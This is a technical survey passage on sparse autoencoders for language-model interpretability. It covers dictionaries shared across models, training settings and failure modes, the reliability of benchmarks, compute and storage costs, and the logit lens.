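Latents for sentence structure, such as one that fires on the last comma of a list, usually kept their role after conversion, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. The team saw a similar split when they used the maps to carry steering directions for languages from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. With the converted direction for German, 83% of the 9B model's responses were in German, compared with 85% for a direction computed on the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. It is therefore risky to assume that a latent's old label still applies after conversion. All three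 pairs came from within one model family and shared a tokenizer, so these results may not hold for unrelated models.

### One adapter pair per model

Stitching requires separate maps for every pair of models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connected each model to a common space. They trained the space on activations from the middle layers of four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Because the models have different tokenizers, they recorded activations only at points in the text where all four tokenizers ended a token.

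The method first rescales each model's activations so that they vary by similar amounts in all directions. A linear adapter then maps them to 3,072 numbers, and a small network shared by all the models adjusts the result. A second shared network and a second adapter map this back to the model's own activations. The system is trained to recover each model's activations and to predict one model's activations from another's. It is also trained to keep different models' representations of the same text close together in the common space, and representations of different texts apart.

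After training, the team froze the common space and attached OLMo 2 7B by fitting only its two adapters. They trained the adapters to reconstruct OLMo's activations and to map each text to the average of the other four models' positions for it in the common space. The adapters have about 25 million weights, roughly a tenth as many as a 32,768-latent SAE trained on OLMo's activations. Training on about 10,000 text positions gave nearly as good a fit as training on 100,000.

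Kim and colleagues then trained one SAE in the common space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time, using only the four original models. Its FVU was between 0.132 and 0.145 on those models and 0.106 on OLMo. OLMo's lower figure is misleading because it includes only the SAE's error inside the common space. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, more than the common space has, and passing them through the adapters alone loses about 27% of their variance, compared with less than 2% for the four original models.

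The effect on the models' predictions is a fairer measure. Replacing the activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the loss of the four models by 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for separate SAEs of the same size. For OLMo the increases were 0.40 and 0.13. The shared SAE thus raised the loss two to six times as much. Kim and colleagues also report that the shared SAE kept 94–99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but they measure this against setting the activation to zero, which is a lenient test.

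The latents did agree well between models. Given the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, and OLMo agreed with the others as well as they agreed with each other. One latent, which the team chose from those with high agreement, fired on nationalities such as "Pakistani", "Swedish" and "Egyptian" in all three models for which they give examples.

This common space doesn't work for many models. Before training, the team fitted a linear map between Llama's activations and each candidate's, and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. It succeeded more than 98% of the time for four candidates, but less than 5% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 mini, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, which the team excluded. The fixed size of the space is also a problem for models with longer activation vectors. The adapters for Qwen3 14B kept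 only 59% of the variance in its activations.

### SharedSAE

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train one dictionary directly on several models, without the intermediate space. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the latents correspond by number, so latent 500 in one model should mean the same as latent 500 in another. They used the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with activations from about 85% of the way through each model. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time.

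Training works as follows:

1. **Align the text.** One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The program extends each model's window until all the windows contain the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each.
2. **Normalise the scores.** Each encoder scores every latent. The program divides each model's list of scores by the list's length as a vector, so that all models have equal influence. Ognev and colleagues call the results votes.
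3. **Choose latents jointly.** The program adds up the votes and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. This is the joint TopK. Each model keeps its own original scores for those latents.
4. **Reconstruct.** Each decoder rebuilds its model's activation from that model's own scores, and also from every other model's scores after rescaling. The loss includes both kinds of error.
5. **Drop votes.** Half the time, the votes of one randomly chosen model decide which latents all the models use. This is vote dropout, and it prepares each encoder to work alone, since a user will normally run only one model.

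For example, suppose only one of three latents can be active, and a model with small activations scores them 4, 3 and 0 while a model with large activations scores them 0, 300 and 400. Adding the raw scores gives 4, 303 and 400, so the third latent is selected even though the first model scores it 0. Dividing each model's scores by their Euclidean norm, which is 5 for the first model and 500 for the second, gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0 for the first and 0, 0.6 and 0.8 for the second. The totals are then 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the second latent is selected. It keeps its raw scores as its values, 3 in the first model and 300 in the second.

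Both precautions matter. Typical activation sizes in the four models differed by a factor of about a thousand, and with raw scores Gemma accounted for 93% of the total vote. When Gemma ran alone, the explained variance was 0.73 with vote dropout and 0.16 without it. Both figures come from earlier, smaller training runs.

### How close it comes to separate dictionaries

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a separate SAE for each model, a crosscoder and two older shared designs, USAE and SPARC. USAE picks one model at random for each batch, encodes its activations, and trains every model's decoder on the result. SPARC, like SharedSAE, chooses latents from the sum of the models' scores, but it doesn't balance the models' contributions or prepare each encoder to work alone. The table gives averages over the four models, with Gemma's explained variance listed separately. All the shared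 designs except the crosscoder encode each model's activation without using the others.

| Method | Explained variance | Explained variance, Gemma 3 1B | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.882 |

Cross-entropy recovered here compares each reconstruction with the average activation instead of with zero, which is a harder test. The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder are largely due to Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale. On the other three models, SPARC explained 73–75% of the variance and the crosscoder 68–69%.

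SharedSAE leaves about 17% more variance unexplained than separate SAEs. Its scores imply that it adds about 60% more loss than a separate SAE on Qwen3, but only 3–7% more on the other three models. This penalty is much smaller than the one in Kim and colleagues' common space, though the two studies used different models and numbers of active latents.

The shared dictionary reduces the labelling work, since there are 32,768 latents to describe instead of 131,072. Training it takes no less compute, because its four encoders and decoders have as many weights as four separate SAEs of the same width. The final run took about four hours on one GPU.

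### Whether the labels carry over

Most of that saving depends on a label from one model being right for the others. Ognev and colleagues tested 100 latents with FADE, an automatic method for scoring labels. Labels with a clarity score of at least 0.9 in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four. When the team wrote a label from each model's examples and kept the clearest, the average was 0.89. These averages are high, but only 17% of the latents had a label that passed with the first approach, and 30% with the second. Only 4% to 10% of labels for the separate SAEs passed, so the low pass rates seem to come from the labelling or the test rather than from sharing.

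In another test, they labeled each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's examples, without seeing the other models' labels. For 88 of the latents, all four labels described the same concept. The team had chosen most of these latents because they were widely used and behaved similarly across models, so a random sample would probably do worse.

Amplifying a latent had less similar effects across models. The team added each latent's direction to the activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The overlap understates the agreement somewhat, because a latent for rock layers promoted English words like "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. In a steering test with 12 latents, those for broad topics steered most or all of the models, while those that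 detect a particular kind of token, such as month names, steered none.

### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

One can attach another model to a finished dictionary without changing its latents or labels. The new model gets its own encoder and decoder, which train on the same texts as the original models. During training, the original models jointly determine the active latents half the time, and the new model's own scores determine them the other half. Without the new model's own scores in training, the dictionary explained only 35% of the variance for Qwen3.5 2B running alone, compared with 78% with them.

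To test this, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models and attached the fourth, repeating the process so that each of the four was left out of training once. The attached models had an explained variance of 0.77 to 0.81, which is 97–98% of what separate SAEs achieved after the same number of passes over the data, and 94–96% of what the fully trained SAEs in the table above achieved. Each attachment took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU.

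The method also worked on models very different from the original four. Qwen3.5 2B replaces most of its standard attention with a different mechanism, and attaching it took 67 minutes. On Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B and the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, the method matched SAEs trained separately for each model. A simpler approach did much worse. It mapped the new model's activations linearly onto those of Qwen3 and used Qwen3's encoder. For Gemma, this reached 69% of a separate SAE's explained variance, compared with 98% for a new encoder and decoder.

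The new encoder and decoder have as many weights as a separate SAE of the same width, so attaching a model still takes a full training job, though a short one. It also requires activations from the original models on the same text. The main advantage is that the dictionary already has labels, but these need checking for chat models, because Ognev and colleagues tested only one chat model, on ordinary web text.

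### Agreement that training may force

SharedSAE's latents behave similarly across models. When each model's 128 latents are selected using only that model's scores, an average of 59 are the same in all four models. The median correlation between a latent's values in two models is 0.79. For separate SAEs, it is only 0.43 when each latent is paired with its best match in another model's dictionary.

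Some of this agreement comes from the training. Choosing latents jointly makes the same ones fire in every model, and the loss rewards scores from one model that can reconstruct another's activation. Removing this cross-model reconstruction term in a smaller run lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Attaching new models isn't an independent test either, because their encoders train partly on latents chosen using the original models.

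But training can't make an encoder detect something that isn't in the activations. The agreement also held on Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data, with a correlation of 0.72. So all four models probably contain the information behind most of these latents, in a form a simple encoder can read. It is less clear whether each model would naturally divide up its activations this way. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different random seeds had a best-match correlation of 0.77, well above the 0.43 between different models, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the whole difference.

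### Features found in only one model

A shared dictionary may be least useful for finding what is unusual about a model. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that responded in only one model and found 24 (0.07% of the dictionary), 21 of them in Gemma. The models may have few unique features, since all four are small base models and the team used only English educational web text. But the loss also favours latents that help reconstruct several models at once, so a feature that only one model has could easily end up in the variance that the shared dictionary leaves unexplained. An SAE trained on that model alone would be better for studying such a feature.

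It is also unclear how well sharing works at scale. SharedSAE's models all have about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues attached models with up to 14.8 billion, but lost much of the detail in the largest, and the largest model in the stitching experiments was Gemma 2 9B. Each of these methods also covers only one layer per model, so every additional layer needs another dictionary. SharedSAE isn't limited to late layers, since a smaller run at half depth reached 92–96% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. Tracing a computation through several models would require either a shared dictionary at every layer or one that spans both layers and models, and none of the three teams trained either.

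## Training a new dictionary and what it costs

When no existing dictionary fits and fine-tuning one doesn't help, the remaining option is to train a new one. For one layer of a small or medium-sized model, this usually takes a few hours to a few days on a data-centre GPU and costs about ten to a few hundred dollars. Covering every layer of a large model takes far more compute, storage and labelling.

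### Site and layer

For inspection and steering, researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream near the middle of the model, because early layers mostly represent individual words and the last layers mostly determine the next token. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the 32 layers in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs for layers 16 and 24 had lower reconstruction error than the one for layer 8. The team then used the SAEs to find gaps in a toxicity detector's training data, and using layer 16 gave a detector that scored 3.46 points higher than using layer 24.

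A middle layer also saves compute, because the program can stop running the model there. But tracing a computation requires a dictionary at every layer, preferably a transcoder.

### Text and token count

The default is broad web text for a base model, and conversations that include the model's own answers for a chat model.

*Domain-specific SAEs* compares several ways to get an SAE for a specialised subject such as medicine, using layer 12 of Gemma 2B. Training an SAE directly on the specialised text and fine-tuning a general SAE on it were the best at preserving the model's predictions on that text. A third kind of SAE found features that were rarer and less similar to those in the general SAE, and human raters preferred them in a blind test. The post also mentions an approach from Anthropic that mixes the specialised text into ordinary pretraining text, which is probably the simplest choice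 for someone who needs to cover both kinds of text.

The number of tokens used to train published SAEs varies more than a hundredfold. Li and colleagues made three passes over 113 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion for SAEs with 16,000 latents, 16 billion for those with a million, and 8 billion for the rest. The main reason to use more tokens is rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 500 times in 500 million tokens and 8,000 times in 8 billion. For a first dictionary at one layer, 500 million to a billion tokens is reasonable.

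### Normalisation and first tokens

Dividing the activations by one constant per site, as in Gemma Scope 2, lets the same training settings work at different layers. The SAE's training data should exclude activations from the start marker, end marker and padding, though these tokens should remain in the model's input.

A single token per passage can dominate the loss. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, reports that activations at the start of a text were about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma 2 2B and 55 times as long in Qwen2.5 3B. The squared length of such a Qwen activation is about 3,000 times the ordinary value. In a passage of 1,024 tokens, that one position would account for three quarters of the total squared length, and much of the SAE's training would go toward fitting it.

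### Width and sparsity

A common width is 16 times the length of the activations. The Qwen team used this width for most of the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. Li and colleagues tested how much width and the number of active latents matter by training TopK SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. The last column gives the resulting toxicity detector's score out of 100.

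| Latents | Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 | 0.169 | 59.7 |
| 65,536 | 20 | 0.159 | 62.6 |
| 131,072 | 20 | 0.155 | 62.7 |
| 65,536 | 10 | 0.182 | 61.6 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 0.138 | 62.9 |

Doubling the number of active latents from 20 to 40 reduced the error by 13%, while doubling the width from 65,536 to 131,072 reduced it by only 2%. Neither change improved the detector much. A wider dictionary also takes more compute to train and more work to label, which is another reason to start with a moderate width.

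### Architecture

TopK keeps the K highest scores for every token, however complicated the token is. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so only the average number per token is fixed. Suppose K is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, one with the scores 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the batch, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, the program converts BatchTopK's rule into a fixed threshold, because a latent's value for one token shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, recommends BatchTopK as easy to train and lists plain TopK as a legacy design, though the Qwen team still used TopK in 2026.

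Decode Research considers JumpReLU, with its learned thresholds, possibly better than BatchTopK but harder to train. With Google DeepMind's original penalty, the guide recommends at least 2 billion tokens; a variant from Anthropic is easier to train but has more settings. The original penalty also doesn't let the user choose L0 directly. One has to try several penalty weights and see what L0 each produces. McDougall and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that has a target L*:

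λ (2 / L*) (L0 − L*)²

If the target is 50, a token with 50 active latents adds nothing to the loss, a token with 40 or 60 adds 4λ, and a token with 100 adds 100λ.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing width inside one another. With widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, the reconstruction part of the loss is

‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₃₈₄‖²

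where each x̂ uses only the first 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 latents. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, which favours common and general features. Narrower ones end up further down the list. This takes longer to train, and if the smallest dictionary is too narrow, its latents may blend features that tend to occur together. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. It is worth the trouble when broad concepts matter, while BatchTopK is the easier choice for a first attempt.

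### Training settings

The configuration file of a published SAE for a similar model is the most reliable starting point. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations and a learning rate that rose to 0.00007 over the first 1,000 steps. They increased the sparsity penalty gradually over 10,000 steps, because a strong penalty can permanently stop latents from firing if it is applied before they have learned anything. They initialized each latent's detecting direction to equal its writing direction. After every update, they rescaled the writing directions to length 1, which makes the values of different latents comparable.

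McDougall and colleagues added a final stage for a few of their SAEs. They ran the language model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and trained the SAE on

(squared error + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

where KL measures how much the model's predictions have changed, β sets how much weight that change gets, and α rescales it to the size of the squared error. An ordinary SAE treats all errors of the same size alike, while this loss puts more weight on errors that affect the predictions.

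### Recognising a failed run

Some failures show up in the training curves, but others leave the FVU and L0 looking good.

**Dead latents** never fire, so they take up memory without representing anything. They are easy to find by counting how often each latent fires over several million tokens. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The Qwen team gave this term a weight of 1/32, and almost all of the released SAEs had a negligible number of dead latents.

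In **feature splitting**, several narrow latents divide a broad concept between them. No single latent fires on all examples of the concept, but a small group together covers them. One can measure this by comparing a classifier that uses only the best latent with one that uses the best five. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin found an average accuracy of 0.76 with one latent and 0.80 with five across 113 classification tasks. A narrower dictionary or Matryoshka training may reduce splitting.

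**Absorption** is harder to notice. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "starts with L" and (0, 1) means "lion", so the token "lion" has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with a latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct it. An SAE can lower its L0 by giving the lion latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs (1, 1) almost exactly by firing at 1.41. The "starts with L" latent then does not fire on "lion". The reconstruction is still good, and the label looks right because every word that activates the latent does start with L. The failure shows up only when one runs a list of words that start with L through the model and some of them never activate the latent. Matryoshka training reduces absorption too.

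If L0 is too low, the FVU is high and latents tend to merge features that often occur together. If it is too high, a token activates many latents with no obvious connection to the text. Chanin trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that too high an L0 did little harm to the latents' directions but made the latents fire at the wrong times. Latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens are another warning sign. McDougall and colleagues removed all such latents by adding a penalty on very frequent ones.

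An SAE trained on **the wrong text** has a low FVU on that text and a high one on the text of interest. It can also have latents that respond to nothing in particular. Cho and colleagues looked for these by feeding models random sequences of tokens and counting the latents that fired on more than 10% of them. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own output had fewer such latents than SAEs trained on web text.

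### How far to trust the benchmarks

After these checks, a natural next step is to run a standard benchmark and keep the SAE with the best score. In May 2026 Chanin tested this approach with six of the tests in *SAEBench*. Two of them, sparse probing (5 datasets) and sae-probes (113 datasets), measure how well a classifier can recognise labelled concepts from a few latents. RAVEL is the test of whether a model can be made to place Paris in Japan without changing the city's language, and autointerp scores the latents' labels.

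The other two remove latents and measure the effect. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where all doctors are men, and tests whether removing the latents for gender corrects the bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one profession and tests whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse.

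Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, separation of attributes | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
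| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With TPP, a difference between two SAEs has to be almost as large as the average score before it means anything.

A benchmark can give consistent scores without measuring how well an SAE recovers features, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs reasonably well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 on mixed tasks. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. SCR gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When SCR removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

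The last experiment is the most relevant to choosing training settings. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores consistently separated the variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. The others are sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's separation score. On several of the remaining scores, the best variant was different for each seed.

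Even sae-probes can fail to distinguish SAEs with very different widths and amounts of training data. Twelve Gemma 2 2B SAEs tested by chanind-goodfire had between 32,768 and 524,288 latents and were trained on between 114 and 909 million tokens. All scored between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is chance, and the smallest detectable difference was 0.028. Either the extra width and data added nothing, or the benchmark can't detect what they added. A benchmark can reveal a seriously bad dictionary, but a small improvement from a single run is a poor reason to change a setting. Reconstruction error and a few hand-made tests for the concepts of interest are more useful for choosing settings.

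### Labelling

Labelling a latent with a language model is cheap, but the cost adds up over many layers. Qwen3.5-27B has 81,920 latents per layer in *Qwen-Scope*, or 5.2 million over its 64 layers. Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $200 per million latents, which would be about $16 for one layer and $1,050 for all of them. Testing the labels as well costs more. Chanin spent about $30 on 20 autointerp runs, which both write and score labels. If each run covered the benchmark's default of 1,000 latents, that is $1.50 per thousand, or about $120 per layer and $7,900 for the whole model. Labelling only the latents that fire on the text being studied may be cheaper.

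Li and colleagues used two simple safeguards when labelling latents with GPT-4o-mini. The model could answer "Cannot Tell" when the passages had nothing in common, and in a separate conversation it checked whether its summary fitted the passages. It also selected latents relevant to three tasks, and two people checked a sample. Both judged the latent relevant in 84–86% of cases and irrelevant in 4–6%, and the rest were unclear. This supports using a small model for a first pass, though relevance to a task is easier to judge than the accuracy of a label.

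### What to publish with the weights

A dictionary is hard for others to use without a record of how its creator trained it. SAELens saves most of this in a file called cfg.json, and the library can load an SAE from Hugging Face given the name of the upload and the path to the SAE. The record should include:

- the exact model checkpoint, the site, the layer, and whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1
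- the training text, number of tokens, passage length and any tokens left out
- the normalisation constant, whether the weights already include it, and how the encoder handles the decoder's offset
- the architecture, width, target L0 and random seed
- the FVU, L0, added loss and share of dead latents, with the text used to measure them
- the labels, their scores and the model that wrote them

It also helps to publish a second SAE that differs only in its random seed, so users can see which latents recur. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its SAEs.

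### Parameters, memory and storage

Qwen3.5-27B is a useful example because its SAEs are typical in design but the model is fairly large. Its activations have 5,120 numbers, and 16 times that is the width of 81,920. The encoder and decoder matrices together have

2 × 5,120 × 81,920 ≈ 839 million weights per layer

839 million × 64 ≈ 53.7 billion weights for all layers

The full set of SAEs is therefore about twice the size of the model it describes.

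Training an SAE takes more memory than storing its finished weights. Ordinary 32-bit training needs 16 bytes per weight: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, the standard training algorithm. That comes to 13.4 GB for one layer's SAE. The first half of the model takes about 27 GB in 16-bit precision, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU together with the SAE being trained. Training the SAEs for all 64 layers at once would take about 859 GB, or at least 11 such GPUs, not counting the memory for the model.

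Storing activations takes even more space. For a billion tokens at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one layer needs

1 billion × 5,120 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 terabytes

and all 64 layers need about 655 terabytes.

Training the SAE while the model runs avoids storing them:

1. The program runs the model on a group of passages and records the activations at the chosen site.
2. It puts them into a buffer and shuffles them, because neighbouring tokens are similar and a batch from one passage would teach the SAE too much about that passage. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled about a million activations at a time, which for Qwen3.5-27B would take 10 GB.
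3. It draws batches from the buffer, updates the SAE with each batch and discards the activations.
4. When the buffer runs low, it refills it with activations from new passages.

If activations are not stored, every new run has to regenerate them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, so they stored theirs and could retrain SAEs with different settings. Storage also has to be fast, since training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B requires reading more than 1 GiB per second. Not storing activations is simpler for a single run, or for several SAEs that can train side by side on the same activations.

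### The cost of one dictionary

Reported training times vary widely, even for models of similar size. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives total times for batches of 30 SAEs, each trained on about 500 million tokens. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about a day on one GPU for a language model. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes two unusually long runs with a width 64 times the activation length. The H100 is a newer, faster Nvidia GPU than the A100 and A800.

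| Source | Model | Training text | GPU-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 2B | 500 million tokens | 1.1 (A800) |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Gemma 2 9B | 500 million tokens | 4 (A800) |
| Chanin | Gemma 2 2B | 300 million tokens | 3 (H100) |
| Chanin | Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 billion tokens | 12 (H100) |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B chat | 113 million tokens, three times | 18 (H100) |
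| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | A language model | Not stated | 24 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen3 1.7B | 80 GB of text | 116 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 80 GB of text | 352 (A100) |

The run by Li and colleagues took 4.41 hours on four H100s. Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company, listed an H100 at $4.00 an hour in May 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $71, and Chanin's runs about $12 and $48. The two runs on small Qwen models used the same text and the same ratio of width to activation length, yet one took three times as many GPU-hours. Software and hardware set-up can evidently matter as much as the size of the job.

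A consumer graphics card should be enough to train an SAE for a small model. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* needed at most 20 GB of memory, and cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 have 24 GB. Such a card is several times slower than an A800, so a run that takes one hour on an A800 might take most of a working day. The closest direct evidence is an SAE for a vision model in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which took about 12 hours to train on two RTX 3090s.

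Most of the compute for training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a single layer usually goes to running the language model. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* reports a 26-minute run, but that excludes the time to generate the activations. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. For Qwen3.5-27B, running the first half of the model therefore takes 27 billion operations per token, while training the SAE for layer 32 takes 5 billion. Training SAEs for all 64 layers in one pass takes 54 billion operations per token to run the model and 322 billion to train the SAEs, or about 6 billion per layer instead of 32 billion.

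These figures give a rough price. In full precision, chanind-goodfire's software took 0.18 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 1.2 billion weights. At that rate, a Qwen3.5-27B SAE would need about 8 H100-hours for a billion tokens. Running half the model at 40% of the GPU's top speed would add about 19 hours. One layer would therefore cost about $110, and all 64 layers about $2,300. With the 8 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for most of their SAEs, the full set would cost about $18,000. Failed runs and tests of different settings would add to this.

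### The cost of a full suite

Google DeepMind's suites cost much more because they cover several models, three sites per layer and many combinations of width and L0. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 SAEs for the original Gemma Scope, using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A fifth of that would take one H100 roughly 42,000 hours at 40% of its top speed and cost about $170,000 at Spheron's price. Google used its own chips, so this is only a rough guide to the scale.

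Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues trained more than a trillion parameters for it, compared with about 44 billion in total across the five sizes of Gemma 3.

Dictionaries that span layers grow especially fast with the number of layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents at each layer write to that layer and every later one, so a model with 64 layers needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 decoder matrices instead of 64. At the width used for Qwen3.5-27B, the decoders alone would have about 870 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute by skipping latents that are zero, and spread the weights over many chips. They also started training from the latents of finished single-layer SAEs, leaving out those that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer. They trained cross-layer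 transcoders only for the two smallest models.

### Cheaper training methods

Most of the memory in SAE training goes to numbers that don't need full precision. chanind-goodfire trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B with eleven combinations of precision. Storing the weights in 16 bits did no measurable harm. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits as well reduced the memory for an SAE with 262,144 latents from 50 to 22 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Scores on sae-probes didn't change detectably.

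This saving comes with an easily missed increase in error on unusual inputs. On the very large activations at the start of a text, which were not in the training data, the SAEs with 8-bit averages had 23 times the error of those trained in full precision. Stochastic rounding reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level and added less than 2% to the training time. Ordinary rounding always turns 0.3 into 0, so a long series of small updates can disappear. Stochastic rounding turns 0.3 into 1 in 30% of cases and into 0 otherwise, so the average stays correct.

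JumpReLU needs an extra precaution because storing the averages in 8 bits changed how many latents were active. With the same settings and a target of 100 active latents, L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages and 86 when stochastic rounding was added. The difference didn't show up in the training loss. Keeping the averages for the thresholds in full precision largely restored the original behaviour in a shorter test with one seed. Decode Research's guide warns that SAEs often train badly in 16-bit precision. That doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because chanind-goodfire kept a few sensitive calculations in 32 bits.

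These savings, along with recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, made it possible to train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one H100, with Gemma 2 2B on the same GPU. Each step took 0.78 seconds, so training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost a little over $100. However, the test ran for only 200 steps, and nobody has measured the quality of a finished SAE of this size trained this way.

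Developers can also save compute by training fewer SAEs. A developer who wants a choice of L0 normally trains one SAE for each value. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains a single SAE to work with different numbers of active latents, so users can choose the number after training. Each of its SAEs trained on a billion tokens, and the project took about 20 days of H100 time, including preliminary experiments. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the weaker latents active on a token pointed in increasingly similar directions, which suggests that they partly repeated one another. In the SAE trained for several levels, this similarity fell steadily.

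## The logit lens: reading activations with the model's own output layer

A language model's unembedding scores every token in the vocabulary, normally using only the activation after the last layer. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to activations from earlier layers and found that many of them also gave sensible guesses at the next token. This method, the logit lens, needs no training, labels or dictionary. Researchers soon used it on many other transformers, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods.

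### From an activation to a list of words

To read an activation h, one computes

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding, which has one row of weights per token. Multiplying each row by the normalised activation gives that token a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

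Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output layer are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". Without normalisation, the activation (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and −3. Raising e to those powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 10.16, gives probabilities of about 73% for "Paris", 27% for "Rome" and under 1% for "the".

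In a real model, the logit lens has to include the normalisation step. This step divides the activation by its own size, so (2, 1) and (20, 10) give the same reading. Without it, (20, 10) would give more than 99.9% for "Paris". Activations usually get larger with depth, so a script that skips normalisation can give the top tokens at later layers too high a probability.

### Why unfinished activations are readable

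The method works because the final activation is h plus everything the remaining layers add to the residual stream. The logit lens sets those additions to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). If the remaining layers add (−2, 2) to the activation (2, 1), the final activation is (0, 3) and the model's output is 95% "Rome". The earlier reading of 73% "Paris" is what the model would have predicted if it had skipped those layers.

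The logit lens makes sense only if the earlier layer represents words along the same directions as the unembedding. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the architecture doesn't guarantee this. But the layers share a residual stream, which keeps the same coordinates by default, and training usually penalises large weights, which probably favours many small adjustments over a complete change of coordinates.

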